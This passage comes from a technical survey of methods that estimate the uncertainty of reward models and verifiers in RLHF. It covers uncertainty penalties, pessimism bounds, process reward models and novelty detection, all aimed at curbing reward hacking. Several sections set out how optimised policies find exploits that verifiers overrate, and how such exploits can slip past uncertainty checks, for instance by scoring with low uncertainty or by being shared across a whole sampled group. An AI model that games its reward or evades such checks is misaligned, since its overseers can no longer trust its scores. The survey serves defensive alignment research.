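The same method works for more of the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied it to the low-rank adapter weights (LoRA) of a fine-tuned reward model. They treat the score as approximately linear in those weights, which gives it a variance of

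Λ(x, y) = JᵀΣJ,

where J is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The covariance is Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹ in the notation of *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), where F is the Fisher matrix, a measure of curvature.

Yang and colleagues tested the estimate on outputs chosen for high scores, using a gold model as the judge, as in the ensemble experiments. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 70-million-parameter reward model selected the best. Without an uncertainty estimate, the gold score eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Subtracting a multiple of √Λ or Λ from the reward improved the gold score, and adding the estimate to an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone. The penalty also grew with the number of samples, as expected if selecting from more samples favours responses the reward model has little data on. This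 is direct evidence that the estimate gives a useful warning under optimisation, though the reward model was very small and the judge was simulated.

### Models that output a mean and a variance

A network can also learn to output its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the reward model two outputs, a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. The chance that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is then an average over possible score differences d:

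P = ∫ σ(d) · N(d; μ₁ − μ₂, s₁² + s₂²) dd,

where σ(d) is the usual preference probability for a lead of d points and N is the normal density. Training estimates the integral from 1,000 random draws.

The training data has no labels for the variance, so the model has to learn it by fitting the preference labels. A response with a two-point lead has an 88% chance of being preferred if both variances are zero, but only about 72% if the score difference has a standard deviation of 3. A smaller variance therefore improves the fit when the model ranks a training pair correctly. When it ranks the pair wrongly by two points, a larger variance raises the probability of the observed label from 12% to about 28%. The model thus learns high variance for the kinds of response on which its rankings disagree with the labels. This describes rater disagreement well, but the loss doesn't directly constrain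 the variance of responses unlike any in the data.

Sun and colleagues don't use the variance directly as the uncertainty. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient

BC = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))),

and average it over many comparisons. This choice has an awkward consequence for reward hacking. If all standard deviations are 1 and other responses have a mean of 0, a response that also has a mean of 0 gets an uncertainty of 1. A response with a mean of 6 gets 0.01. An exploit with an extreme score would therefore look almost certain, at least until the policy produced enough of them to overlap one another.

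Two tests show that the measure responds to both kinds of uncertainty. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until about half were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preferences. Average uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text (0.046–0.065) than on ordinary chat (0.031), though the texts from these other domains were ordinary ones that nobody had selected for high scores.

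The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, subtracting the uncertainty from the reward. A separate reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, served as ground truth. Reward hacking began at around 1,500 steps with a standard reward model, but at around 3,000 with the uncertainty penalty, after a higher peak. Without the penalty, the two-output model did only slightly better than the standard one, which suggests that the uncertainty estimate itself contributed to the improvement.

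Uncertainty was less convincing as a warning of reward hacking, because its average rose and then declined over a run that ended in hacking. The penalty may be part of the cause, since it rewards the policy for finding responses that the reward model scores with low uncertainty, whether or not they are good.

### Verifiers of individual steps

Some verifiers, known as process reward models, score each step of a solution. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, asked a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model whether a step contained an error. It wrote ten critiques of each step at a high sampling temperature, each ending in a yes or a no. If p is the probability of "yes" averaged over the critiques, the uncertainty is the entropy

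H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.33 when p is 0.9.

On 1,152 human-labelled steps from 150 competition problems, a randomly chosen wrong verdict had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 68% of the time (AUROC 0.68, where chance is 0.50). A method based on the similarity of the critiques' embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.66, a difference within the variation between runs. The verifier itself was weak, with an accuracy of 77%, compared with 89% for calling every step correct.

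Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into the average entropy within single critiques and the remainder, which reflects disagreement between critiques. They call the remainder epistemic, and it predicted wrong verdicts almost as well as the total. But all the critiques come from the same model, so if it makes the same mistake about a theorem in all ten, the entropy is close to zero. The team left using this estimate against reward hacking to future work.

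Other process reward models predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define a step's success probability as the chance that a given language model, continuing from that step, reaches the correct answer. They estimate it by sampling continuations and counting successes. A flawed step can still lead to a correct answer, so this probability does not measure whether the step is valid.

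Park and colleagues found that existing process reward models were too optimistic, especially on hard problems and about weaker language models. They replaced the output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For quantile q, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss is

q · max(0, p − r) + (1 − q) · max(0, r − p).

At q = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is a low estimate that the true rate will exceed about 90% of the time.

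They measured the improvement by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed success rates across bins of predictions, weighted by bin size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the median prediction's ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.07 on problems from the AIME competition, and from 0.11 to 0.09 on easier problems closer to the calibration data. The largest gains are partly due to the difficulty of the problems. A 1-billion-parameter model solved 0.4% of the AIME problems, so predicting near-certain failure every time would give it a very low ECE.

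The quantile model was trained on success rates as if they were exact, but 8 successes in 16 continuations could easily have been 6 or 10. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep the count. Their model, BetaPRM, outputs a predicted success probability μ and a concentration κ, which together define a Beta distribution over the true success probability. Training maximises the probability of seeing K successes in N continuations under that distribution. The standard deviation is

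√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)),

so a prediction of 0.8 comes with a margin of 0.18 when κ is 4 and 0.04 when κ is 99. An extra training term penalises high κ where μ disagrees with the observed success rate.

Li and colleagues used BetaPRM to choose among 16 solutions to visual mathematics problems, penalising solutions with many uncertain steps. It beat a standard process reward model by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the base model. Using the margins to decide when to stop sampling took 17–34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy was slightly higher. Some of the gain over the standard model may come from better values of μ, because the two models were trained differently. κ is also a network output learned from familiar solutions, so it has the same weakness as the learned variance on unfamiliar ones.

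Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, point out another source of error, which is that the training continuations often come from a stronger model than the one whose solutions the verifier will later score. Suppose the stronger model succeeds from some step 80% of the time, the weaker one succeeds 50% of the time, and the verifier predicts 85%. Only 5 points of the verifier's 35-point error come from failing to learn from its data, and the other 30 come from the difference between the models. Qiao and colleagues classify BetaPRM as addressing the verifier's own error and quantile calibration as addressing the mismatch between models. Their own method addresses both by giving more weight to the members of an ensemble that best explain held-out success counts, and then to those that predict lower success. The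 mismatch keeps changing while a policy is being trained, because the policy itself changes.

### Side-by-side results from *RewardUQ*

Most of these papers test one method on their own data. *RewardUQ* compared four methods under the same conditions:

- 20 small heads on a frozen language model
- eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head
- dropout, which scores a response 20 times with random parts of the final embedding switched off
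- a Bayesian linear head, which is the Laplace approximation described above.

The researchers trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. They started from either general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or versions with up to 8 billion parameters that others had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a standard set of held-out comparisons.

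Each method gives a response an interval, r ± βu. A prediction is confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap, and "confident false" if the wrong response also has the higher score. A confident false prediction is the closest thing in the study to a false approval by an abstaining verifier.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but small heads beat it on one training set. The size of the starting model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen gained most from starting with one already tuned for reward modelling. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly with size than the confident-true rate rose.

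The ranking behind these results doesn't put safety first. With T right and F wrong predictions in total, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

The counts below come from an illustration in *RewardUQ*'s appendix, with this score worked out for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 40 | 70 |
| Unconfident and right | 60 | 30 |
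| Confident and wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Unconfident and wrong | 8 | 5 |
| Ranking score | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Model B ranks higher even though it makes two and a half times as many confident errors as model A, because it is also confident about many more correct answers. A developer whose priority was avoiding false approvals would choose model A.

All the methods were well calibrated. According to *RewardUQ*'s project page, their expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.10, and the corresponding error for the interval bounds was below 0.04. The bound error counts only lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low, so an interval wide enough to cover every possibility would have zero error.

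### Calibration and selected outputs

Calibration is an average over a particular set of inputs. Park and colleagues note that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every input the same confidence, equal to the average success rate. Such a model would be useless for deciding which verdicts to withhold.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so it can also hide rare failures. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 held-out arguments use a certain trick, and the verifier gives each of them a 99% chance of being correct, but all ten are wrong. These errors add at most about 0.001 to the ECE. If a policy learned to use the trick in every response, the verifier's ECE on that policy's outputs would be 0.99.

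*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error from such a shift in terms of the reward model's error on its training distribution and a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. In the example, the trick becomes a thousand times more common. The bound assumes that everything the policy writes had some chance of appearing in the training data.

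Few of these studies checked their estimates under that kind of pressure. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning, and Ye and colleagues scored existing solutions. Park and colleagues measured calibration on ordinary samples. Their harder problems test a change in difficulty rather than selection for high scores. Li and colleagues did select by score, but choosing the best of 16 is mild selection. It shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of about 1.8, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500.

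Uncertainty estimates improved results under heavy optimisation in Yang and colleagues' best-of-n experiment and Sun and colleagues' PPO run. Both teams report averages over many responses, but not what share of the bad responses that optimisation selected had high uncertainty. A developer would need to know that share before relying on a verifier to withhold its verdict on such responses.

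## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to subtract it from the reward. Developers train the policy on r − λu instead of r, where r is the estimated reward, u is its uncertainty and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. Choosing by a lower bound like this is called pessimism. Coste et al. and Zhai et al. both used ensembles to estimate u.

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where optimism about uncertain actions is useful because trying them produces data about them. With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects an overestimate, so an optimistic algorithm picks actions that the dataset barely covers. A policy trained against a fixed reward model has the same problem.

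### The guarantee

Suppose that the true reward r* of every response lies within u of the estimate r. Let a be the response that maximises r − u, and b the response that is really best. Then

r*(a) ≥ r(a) − u(a) ≥ r(b) − u(b) ≥ r*(b) − 2u(b).

The first step holds because a's true reward is at least r(a) − u(a). The second holds because a maximises r − u. The third holds because b's estimate is at most u(b) below its true reward. So the chosen response falls short of the best one by at most twice the uncertainty at the best one.

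Now let c be the response that maximises r alone. The same steps give

r*(c) ≥ r*(b) − u(b) − u(c),

so the possible loss now includes the uncertainty at c, which is whatever response the search turned up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) draws the general lesson that the guarantee for plain estimates depends on the worst error across all options, while the guarantee for lower bounds depends only on the uncertainty at the best option.

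For example, suppose a good answer has a true reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so its lower bound r − u is at least 0.6. Suppose there are also a million exploits with a true reward of 0. As long as the assumption holds, their lower bounds cannot exceed 0, however much the verifier overrates them. The search therefore never chooses an exploit, and adding more exploits doesn't change this.

The guarantee is weak when the best answers are unfamiliar. A correct proof by an unusual method may have a large u, and a pessimistic search will then select a more ordinary answer instead.

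### What the assumption demands

The first step of the proof requires u(a) to be at least as large as the verifier's error at a. A search can return any response, so this must hold at every exploit the policy might find. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) imposes the requirement for every action, and *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) states it as a supremum over all prompts and responses. One exception is enough to break the guarantee. For example, an exploit with a true reward of 0, an estimate of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has a lower bound of 2.5, so it ranks above the earlier good answer.

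Pessimism therefore still needs a worst-case assumption, but about the uncertainty estimate u instead of the verdict. This assumption may be easier to satisfy because u can be too large without violating it. But if the verifier assigns a large u to everything, the guarantee is too weak to be useful even though the assumption holds.

In a small enough problem, counting provides a valid u. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) sets the penalty for a response that appears N times in the data to

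√(4 log(2M/δ)/N),

where M is the number of possible prompt–response pairs and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With a million pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the penalty is 0.84 for a response that appears 100 times and 0.08 for one that appears 10,000 times. A response that never appears gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

Nearly every response a language model writes is new, so counting would penalise almost all of them equally. A practical u has to generalise from similar responses, and the guarantee then depends on assumptions about the true reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to give pessimistic scores. It proves that best-of-n selection using this model does well, without any KL penalty, if the data cover a good policy. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

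Ensemble disagreement can violate the assumption badly, because it leaves out any error that all the members share.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training usually includes a KL penalty as well, so the policy π maximises

E_π[r − λu] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy, usually the starting model. To solve this, define

π̂(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − λu(y))/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r − λu = β log(π̂/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

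β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π̂).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π̂. The best policy is therefore π̂, the reference policy reweighted by exp((r − λu)/β).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The honest answer has a true reward of 1, an estimated reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The exploit has a true reward of 0 and an estimated reward of 2. Let λ = 1 and β = 0.25.

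| | Honest answer's score | Exploit's score | Exploit's share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty penalty | 1.0 | 2.0 | 98% |
| Exploit's uncertainty is 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2% |
| Exploit's uncertainty is 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 97% |

In the second row, u covers the verifier's error of 2 points, so the penalty reverses the preference. In the third row, u doesn't cover the error, so the penalty has almost no effect, and λ would have to exceed 10 to rank the honest answer first.

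The earlier guarantee also applies here. With λ = 1 and the KL term counted for both policies, the penalised policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice the average uncertainty of the other policy's responses. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a similar term for multi-step tasks, where the uncertainty adds up along the best policy's path.

It is less clear whether an uncertainty penalty is needed alongside a KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the plain estimate is enough, without confidence bounds, because the KL penalty limits how much more likely any response can become than under the reference policy. By the formula above, that limit is exp(range/β), where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. For a range of 4 points, the limit is a factor of 55 when β is 1, but about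 2 × 10¹⁷ when β is 0.1, which is too loose to be useful.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) notes that a guarantee of this kind for preference data does include a factor exponential in the reward range divided by β. It also constructs a one-step problem in which the plain estimate fails even though the data cover a good policy. But without a KL penalty, according to the same paper, choosing by the plain estimate is as good in the worst case as choosing by a pessimistic confidence bound. Pessimism helps when the data cover good answers well.

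*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that staying close to the starting model is also not enough when methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its example has three responses with rewards between 0 and 1, and the data cover the best response well and a bad one hardly at all. With several standard methods, an unlucky label on the bad response can produce a poor policy. At any dataset size, the chance that the trained policy's reward is more than 0.15 below the best available is about one in ten or higher.

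They also prove the reverse, that an unlucky label on a good but rarely compared response can make a good starting model worse. Subtracting uncertainty would not help there, because it lowers that response's score further.

### How large the penalty should be

The penalty weight λ is usually tuned by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward that has no separate λ. Given a distribution of plausible rewards for a response, the effective reward is

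−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The formula approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is close to zero. The first two terms of its series expansion give the mean minus variance/(2β). The three common ensemble rules are thus limits or approximations of one formula. A weaker KL penalty (smaller β) calls for a heavier uncertainty penalty.

The approximation can be poor. If five reward models score a response at 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and β is 1, the full formula gives 0.22, slightly above the lowest score. The variance penalty gives 2 − 16/2 = −6, which is lower than any model's score.

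### Penalties built into training

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvPO, which computes uncertainty from the reward model's last-layer embedding, much as the Bayesian linear head does. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an extra constant that the method drops.

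AdvPO finds the output weights, within the margin of error, that make the policy's average reward lowest, and trains the policy against those weights. The resulting penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where b sets the width of the margin, M summarizes the embeddings in the preference data, and g is the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of a set of reference responses. This is less pessimistic than subtracting u from each response's reward. If half of the policy's responses differ from the references in one direction and half differ equally in the opposite direction, g is zero and so is the penalty. That is reasonable on average, because any one set of wrong weights would overrate one half as much as it underrated the other.

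With 7-billion-parameter models and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, u rose along with the gap between estimated and gold reward. Zhang and colleagues then trained on real human preferences and compared outputs using GPT-4 and human labellers. On Reddit summaries, AdvPO beat plain PPO in 75% of comparisons and lost in 18%. It beat a penalty based on three smaller reward models by 77% to 20%. On dialogue, it beat PPO by only 31% to 20%, with the rest tied.

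The reference responses seem to explain a good part of the gain on summaries. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%, but when PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead over PPO fell to 55% against 39%. Subtracting the same uncertainty measure u from each response's reward separately also beat PPO on summaries, by 50% to 30%.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that most penalties also change the scores of familiar responses. In their method, BSPO, the reward model keeps its language-model head and learns to predict the next token in its preference data. When the policy generates a token that has zero probability under this prediction, training assigns that token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of all other tokens unpenalised.

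The reward model was less accurate on responses that contained unsupported tokens. Its preferences matched the gold model's in 75.91% of comparisons when the policy's response contained only supported tokens, but in 58.10% when it contained an unsupported one. In training runs with reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, BSPO's gold reward kept rising, while most of the alternatives, including two penalties based on four-member ensembles, over-optimised.

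Dai and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the one that is best, according to the reward model, among policies that use only supported tokens. But the reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported comparisons, and a policy can write a bad argument using only supported tokens.

### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, make it more costly for the policy to move away from the reference policy on responses with uncertain rewards. They multiply each response's contribution to the KL penalty by its reward variance σ², and the best policy becomes proportional to

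π₀ · exp(r/(βσ²)).

In a simulated choice among three options, the worst option had the most uncertain estimate. Ignoring uncertainty gave a 39% chance of ending up below the starting policy, and dividing by the variance reduced this to 0.15%. The researchers then trained 80 GPT-2 policies each way, using ten reward models to estimate the variance. Of the policies that ignored uncertainty, 29% ended up below the starting policy, compared with 5% of those that accounted for it, and average reward did not differ significantly. In their tests with larger language models, they drew the noisy reward from a known range and defined the true reward as its midpoint, which guaranteed that the uncertainty estimate was correct.

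Dividing lets a high variance improve a negative score, so the zero point of the reward matters. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024, revised 2026) fixes this by first subtracting a variance-weighted average for each prompt. A very uncertain response then scores close to zero, so training barely changes its probability, whereas subtracting a penalty would lower it.

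The revised paper compares the two approaches, using 20 reward models to estimate the variance. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain PPO had a 28–64% chance of ending up below the starting policy, depending on how far the policy could move. Subtracting a variance penalty barely changed this (27–62%), while dividing reduced it to 5–7%. In a simulated choice among 100 options, increasing the subtracted penalty raised the risk from 19% to 33%.

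These results are weaker evidence against subtraction than they seem. The theory behind them treats errors as random noise with an average of zero, so an uncertain response is as likely to be underrated as overrated, and there is little reason to push the policy away from it. But exploits are responses that the verifier overrates. The results also measure how often training makes the policy worse, whereas Coste and colleagues, who found that subtraction helped, measured the gold reward the policy reached.

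### SignCert-PO

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from how Dr. GRPO, a common training algorithm, uses rewards. It samples a group of responses to a prompt and calculates each response's advantage A by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, so an error in the reward does most harm when it gives A the wrong sign.

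Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights of the reward model's output layer would have to move to flip that sign. The distance is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the group average. Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. This amounts to subtracting ε‖h − h̄‖ from the size of the advantage, so responses with unusual features lose the most.

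With ε = 0.3, a response with an advantage of 2 and a feature distance of 10 ends up with an advantage of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score. A response with an advantage of 1 and a distance of 2 stays positive at 0.4. A response with an advantage of −0.5 and a distance of 5 ends up at +1, so training reinforces it even though the reward model scored it below average. Ono and colleagues choose ε so that the advantage changes sign for a set share of each batch, between 10% and 50%.

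The method needs only one reward model and none of its training data. However, it measures how unusual a response is relative to its group, not to the reward model's training data. If every response in a group used the same exploit, the exploit would cancel out of both A and h − h̄.

Ono and colleagues compared it with the other methods by how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's output to a reference response:

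| Win rate, % | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No uncertainty penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Three-model ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
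| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. The ensemble penalty did worse than no penalty on all four summary tasks and better on both instruction tasks. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, but full-size members did no better in the first setting (5.9%). Several entries come from a single run, and the researchers wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO.

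Much of SignCert-PO's lead in the first column comes from avoiding a collapse late in training. The unpenalised policy reached 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. With no penalty but a reward model retrained on the policy's own outputs, the policy finished at 57.6%. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed when the KL coefficient was only 0.001.

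### How a penalty differs from a withheld verdict

A penalised response still receives a score, and a high enough estimate can outweigh the penalty. If r is 10, u is 3 and λ is 1, the response scores 7 and beats the honest answer's 0.8. A verifier that abstained whenever u exceeded 1 would withhold its verdict whatever the value of r. BSPO's fixed minimum for unsupported tokens is closer to abstention, because a high estimate cannot offset it.

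The difference is greatest when r and u grow together. In the earlier example of a linear head that rewards length, each extra unit of length added 0.5 to the reward and about 0.03 to the uncertainty. The penalised score rises with length without limit unless λ is above about 16. A verifier that withheld its verdict whenever u exceeded 0.3 would stop scoring responses after about 9.5 extra units of length, capping the gain from length at about 4.7 points.

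A penalty preserves more information than abstention. It can still rank two moderately uncertain answers, whereas an abstaining verifier treats them alike if both are over the limit. Neither approach catches an exploit with low uncertainty u.

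## Recognising unfamiliar arguments

An exploit can have both a high score and a low uncertainty estimate, so some methods check whether the argument resembles those the verifier learned from. This is called novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection. It might catch exploits because optimisation moves the policy's outputs away from the reward model's training data.

Almost every response is new word for word, so a useful detector has to compare arguments by their form, such as their method and structure. In *CLAWS* (2025), a study of creativity in mathematical solutions, two language models compare each solution with reference solutions. In one example, the references factorise a difference of squares, while the new solution uses the Lifting the Exponent Lemma, so it counts as novel even though it reaches the same answer. A verifier used in training rarely has reference solutions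 for every problem, so most detectors compute a signal from a neural network instead.

### Three signals of novelty

The easiest signal to get is the verifier's own uncertainty. If it gives an argument a 55% chance of being correct, the argument may be unlike anything it has learned to judge.

Another signal is distance in the verifier's internal features. The network turns each argument into a vector e, and the detector measures how far e lies from the average training vector μ. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

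√((e − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(e − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance of the training vectors. It measures each gap relative to the usual variation, so a gap of 3 counts as 3 along a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only as 1 along a feature with a standard deviation of 3.

The third signal is likelihood under a generative model. A language model trained on familiar arguments assigns each new argument x a probability p(x), and a low probability suggests that the argument is unfamiliar.

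### Why the signals miss novel inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that all three signals measure something other than novelty. Most of their experiments use image classifiers, where the failures are easy to see.

A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate familiar inputs from new ones. In one experiment, a small network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks labelled them with 95% accuracy. It was then shown dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the two had nearly the same features. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an input is, was higher for a random dog than for a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

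Li and colleagues tested how well any feature-based detector could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. A real detector could not be trained this way because the novel images would not be available in advance. On a difficult set of novel images, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect, even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. Real detectors did worse, partly because the useful features could not be identified in advance. Keeping only the most useful feature directions for one kind of novel image raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average, but those directions worked less well for other kinds.

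A model can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about novel ones. Classifiers are often unsure about photographs that show several objects, even when such photographs are common in their training data. In tests of 14 image models, an uncertainty threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel ones.

They found the same problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, uncertainty measures accepted more than 92% of examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same task and labels, so the model may have judged many of its examples correctly. A verifier would not need to withhold its verdict on those, so failing to recognise unfamiliar examples is not always dangerous.

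Epistemic uncertainty is an imperfect sign of novelty because it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. Li and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of an image classifier and found that detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the training set grew. In the earlier Bayesian linear head example, feature B stayed uncertain only because the compared responses never differed in it. Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction, so with enough data the uncertainty shrinks in all of them. Collecting more ordinary comparisons could therefore improve a verifier's scores while making its uncertainty a weaker sign of novelty.

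Likelihood has a different problem, which is that it leaves out how probable x is under other sources. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from some other source depend on the ratio p(x | other source)/p(x), and a model of familiar data gives only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel values one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of familiar data gives −3 and 3 the same probability, although novel values almost never fall near −3. This model gives a random novel value a lower probability than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 would do so 92% of the time, because the probability it assigns falls steadily as values increase.

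The numerator of that ratio describes what unfamiliar arguments look like. For a verifier, this depends on which arguments the policy will find, and formal impossibility results rule out a detector that works for every possibility.

Developers can supply examples of unfamiliar inputs, but this helps mainly with similar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines and added an "unseen" class containing cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice. A detector trained on known exploits would probably have the same weakness. Training a classifier to be uncertain on outliers also reduced its accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

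### "Caution" step by step

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, base their novelty signal on the reward model's own features and use it in best-of-n selection. The name refers to curiosity, a technique in reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for reaching situations in which a predictor makes large errors. Caution penalises such errors instead. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model and record its internal features T(x, y) for prompt x and response y, taken from its tenth layer in the main experiments.
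2. Have the policy write ordinary responses to training problems. Nobody needs to label them as right or wrong.
3. Train a second network P to predict T on these responses by minimising the squared error ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
4. For each new candidate response, calculate the prediction error α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
5. Select the candidate with the highest r(x, y) − λα(x, y), where r is the reward model's score.

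The predictor makes small errors on responses like its training examples and larger errors on others, so α serves as a novelty score. The final step applies the uncertainty penalty from the previous section, with α in place of u.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a small reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy. They trained P only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, so the harder mathematics in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were unfamiliar to it. The table gives the accuracy of the response selected from 512 candidates.

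| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Novelty signal alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both combined | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The reward model had peaked with fewer candidates, at 79.3% on GSM8K and 17.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. Combining it with the novelty signal prevented most of the decline on GSM8K but only about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard.

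The choice of features mattered. When P predicted the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Predicting the features more accurately did not make P a better detector. Versions of P built like the reward model had about half the prediction error of simpler versions, but selected correct answers slightly less often (78–80%, against 81–82%). Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the more accurate versions also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

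### Typical answers and correct answers

The predictor learns from whatever the policy usually writes, including its mistakes. A low α means a response is typical of the policy, which is useful evidence of correctness only if typical responses tend to be correct.

On GSM8K, the novelty signal alone provided 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained by combining the two scores. Much of the benefit may therefore come from returning to the policy's usual answer. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is a simpler way to do that, but Yu and colleagues did not compare their method with it.

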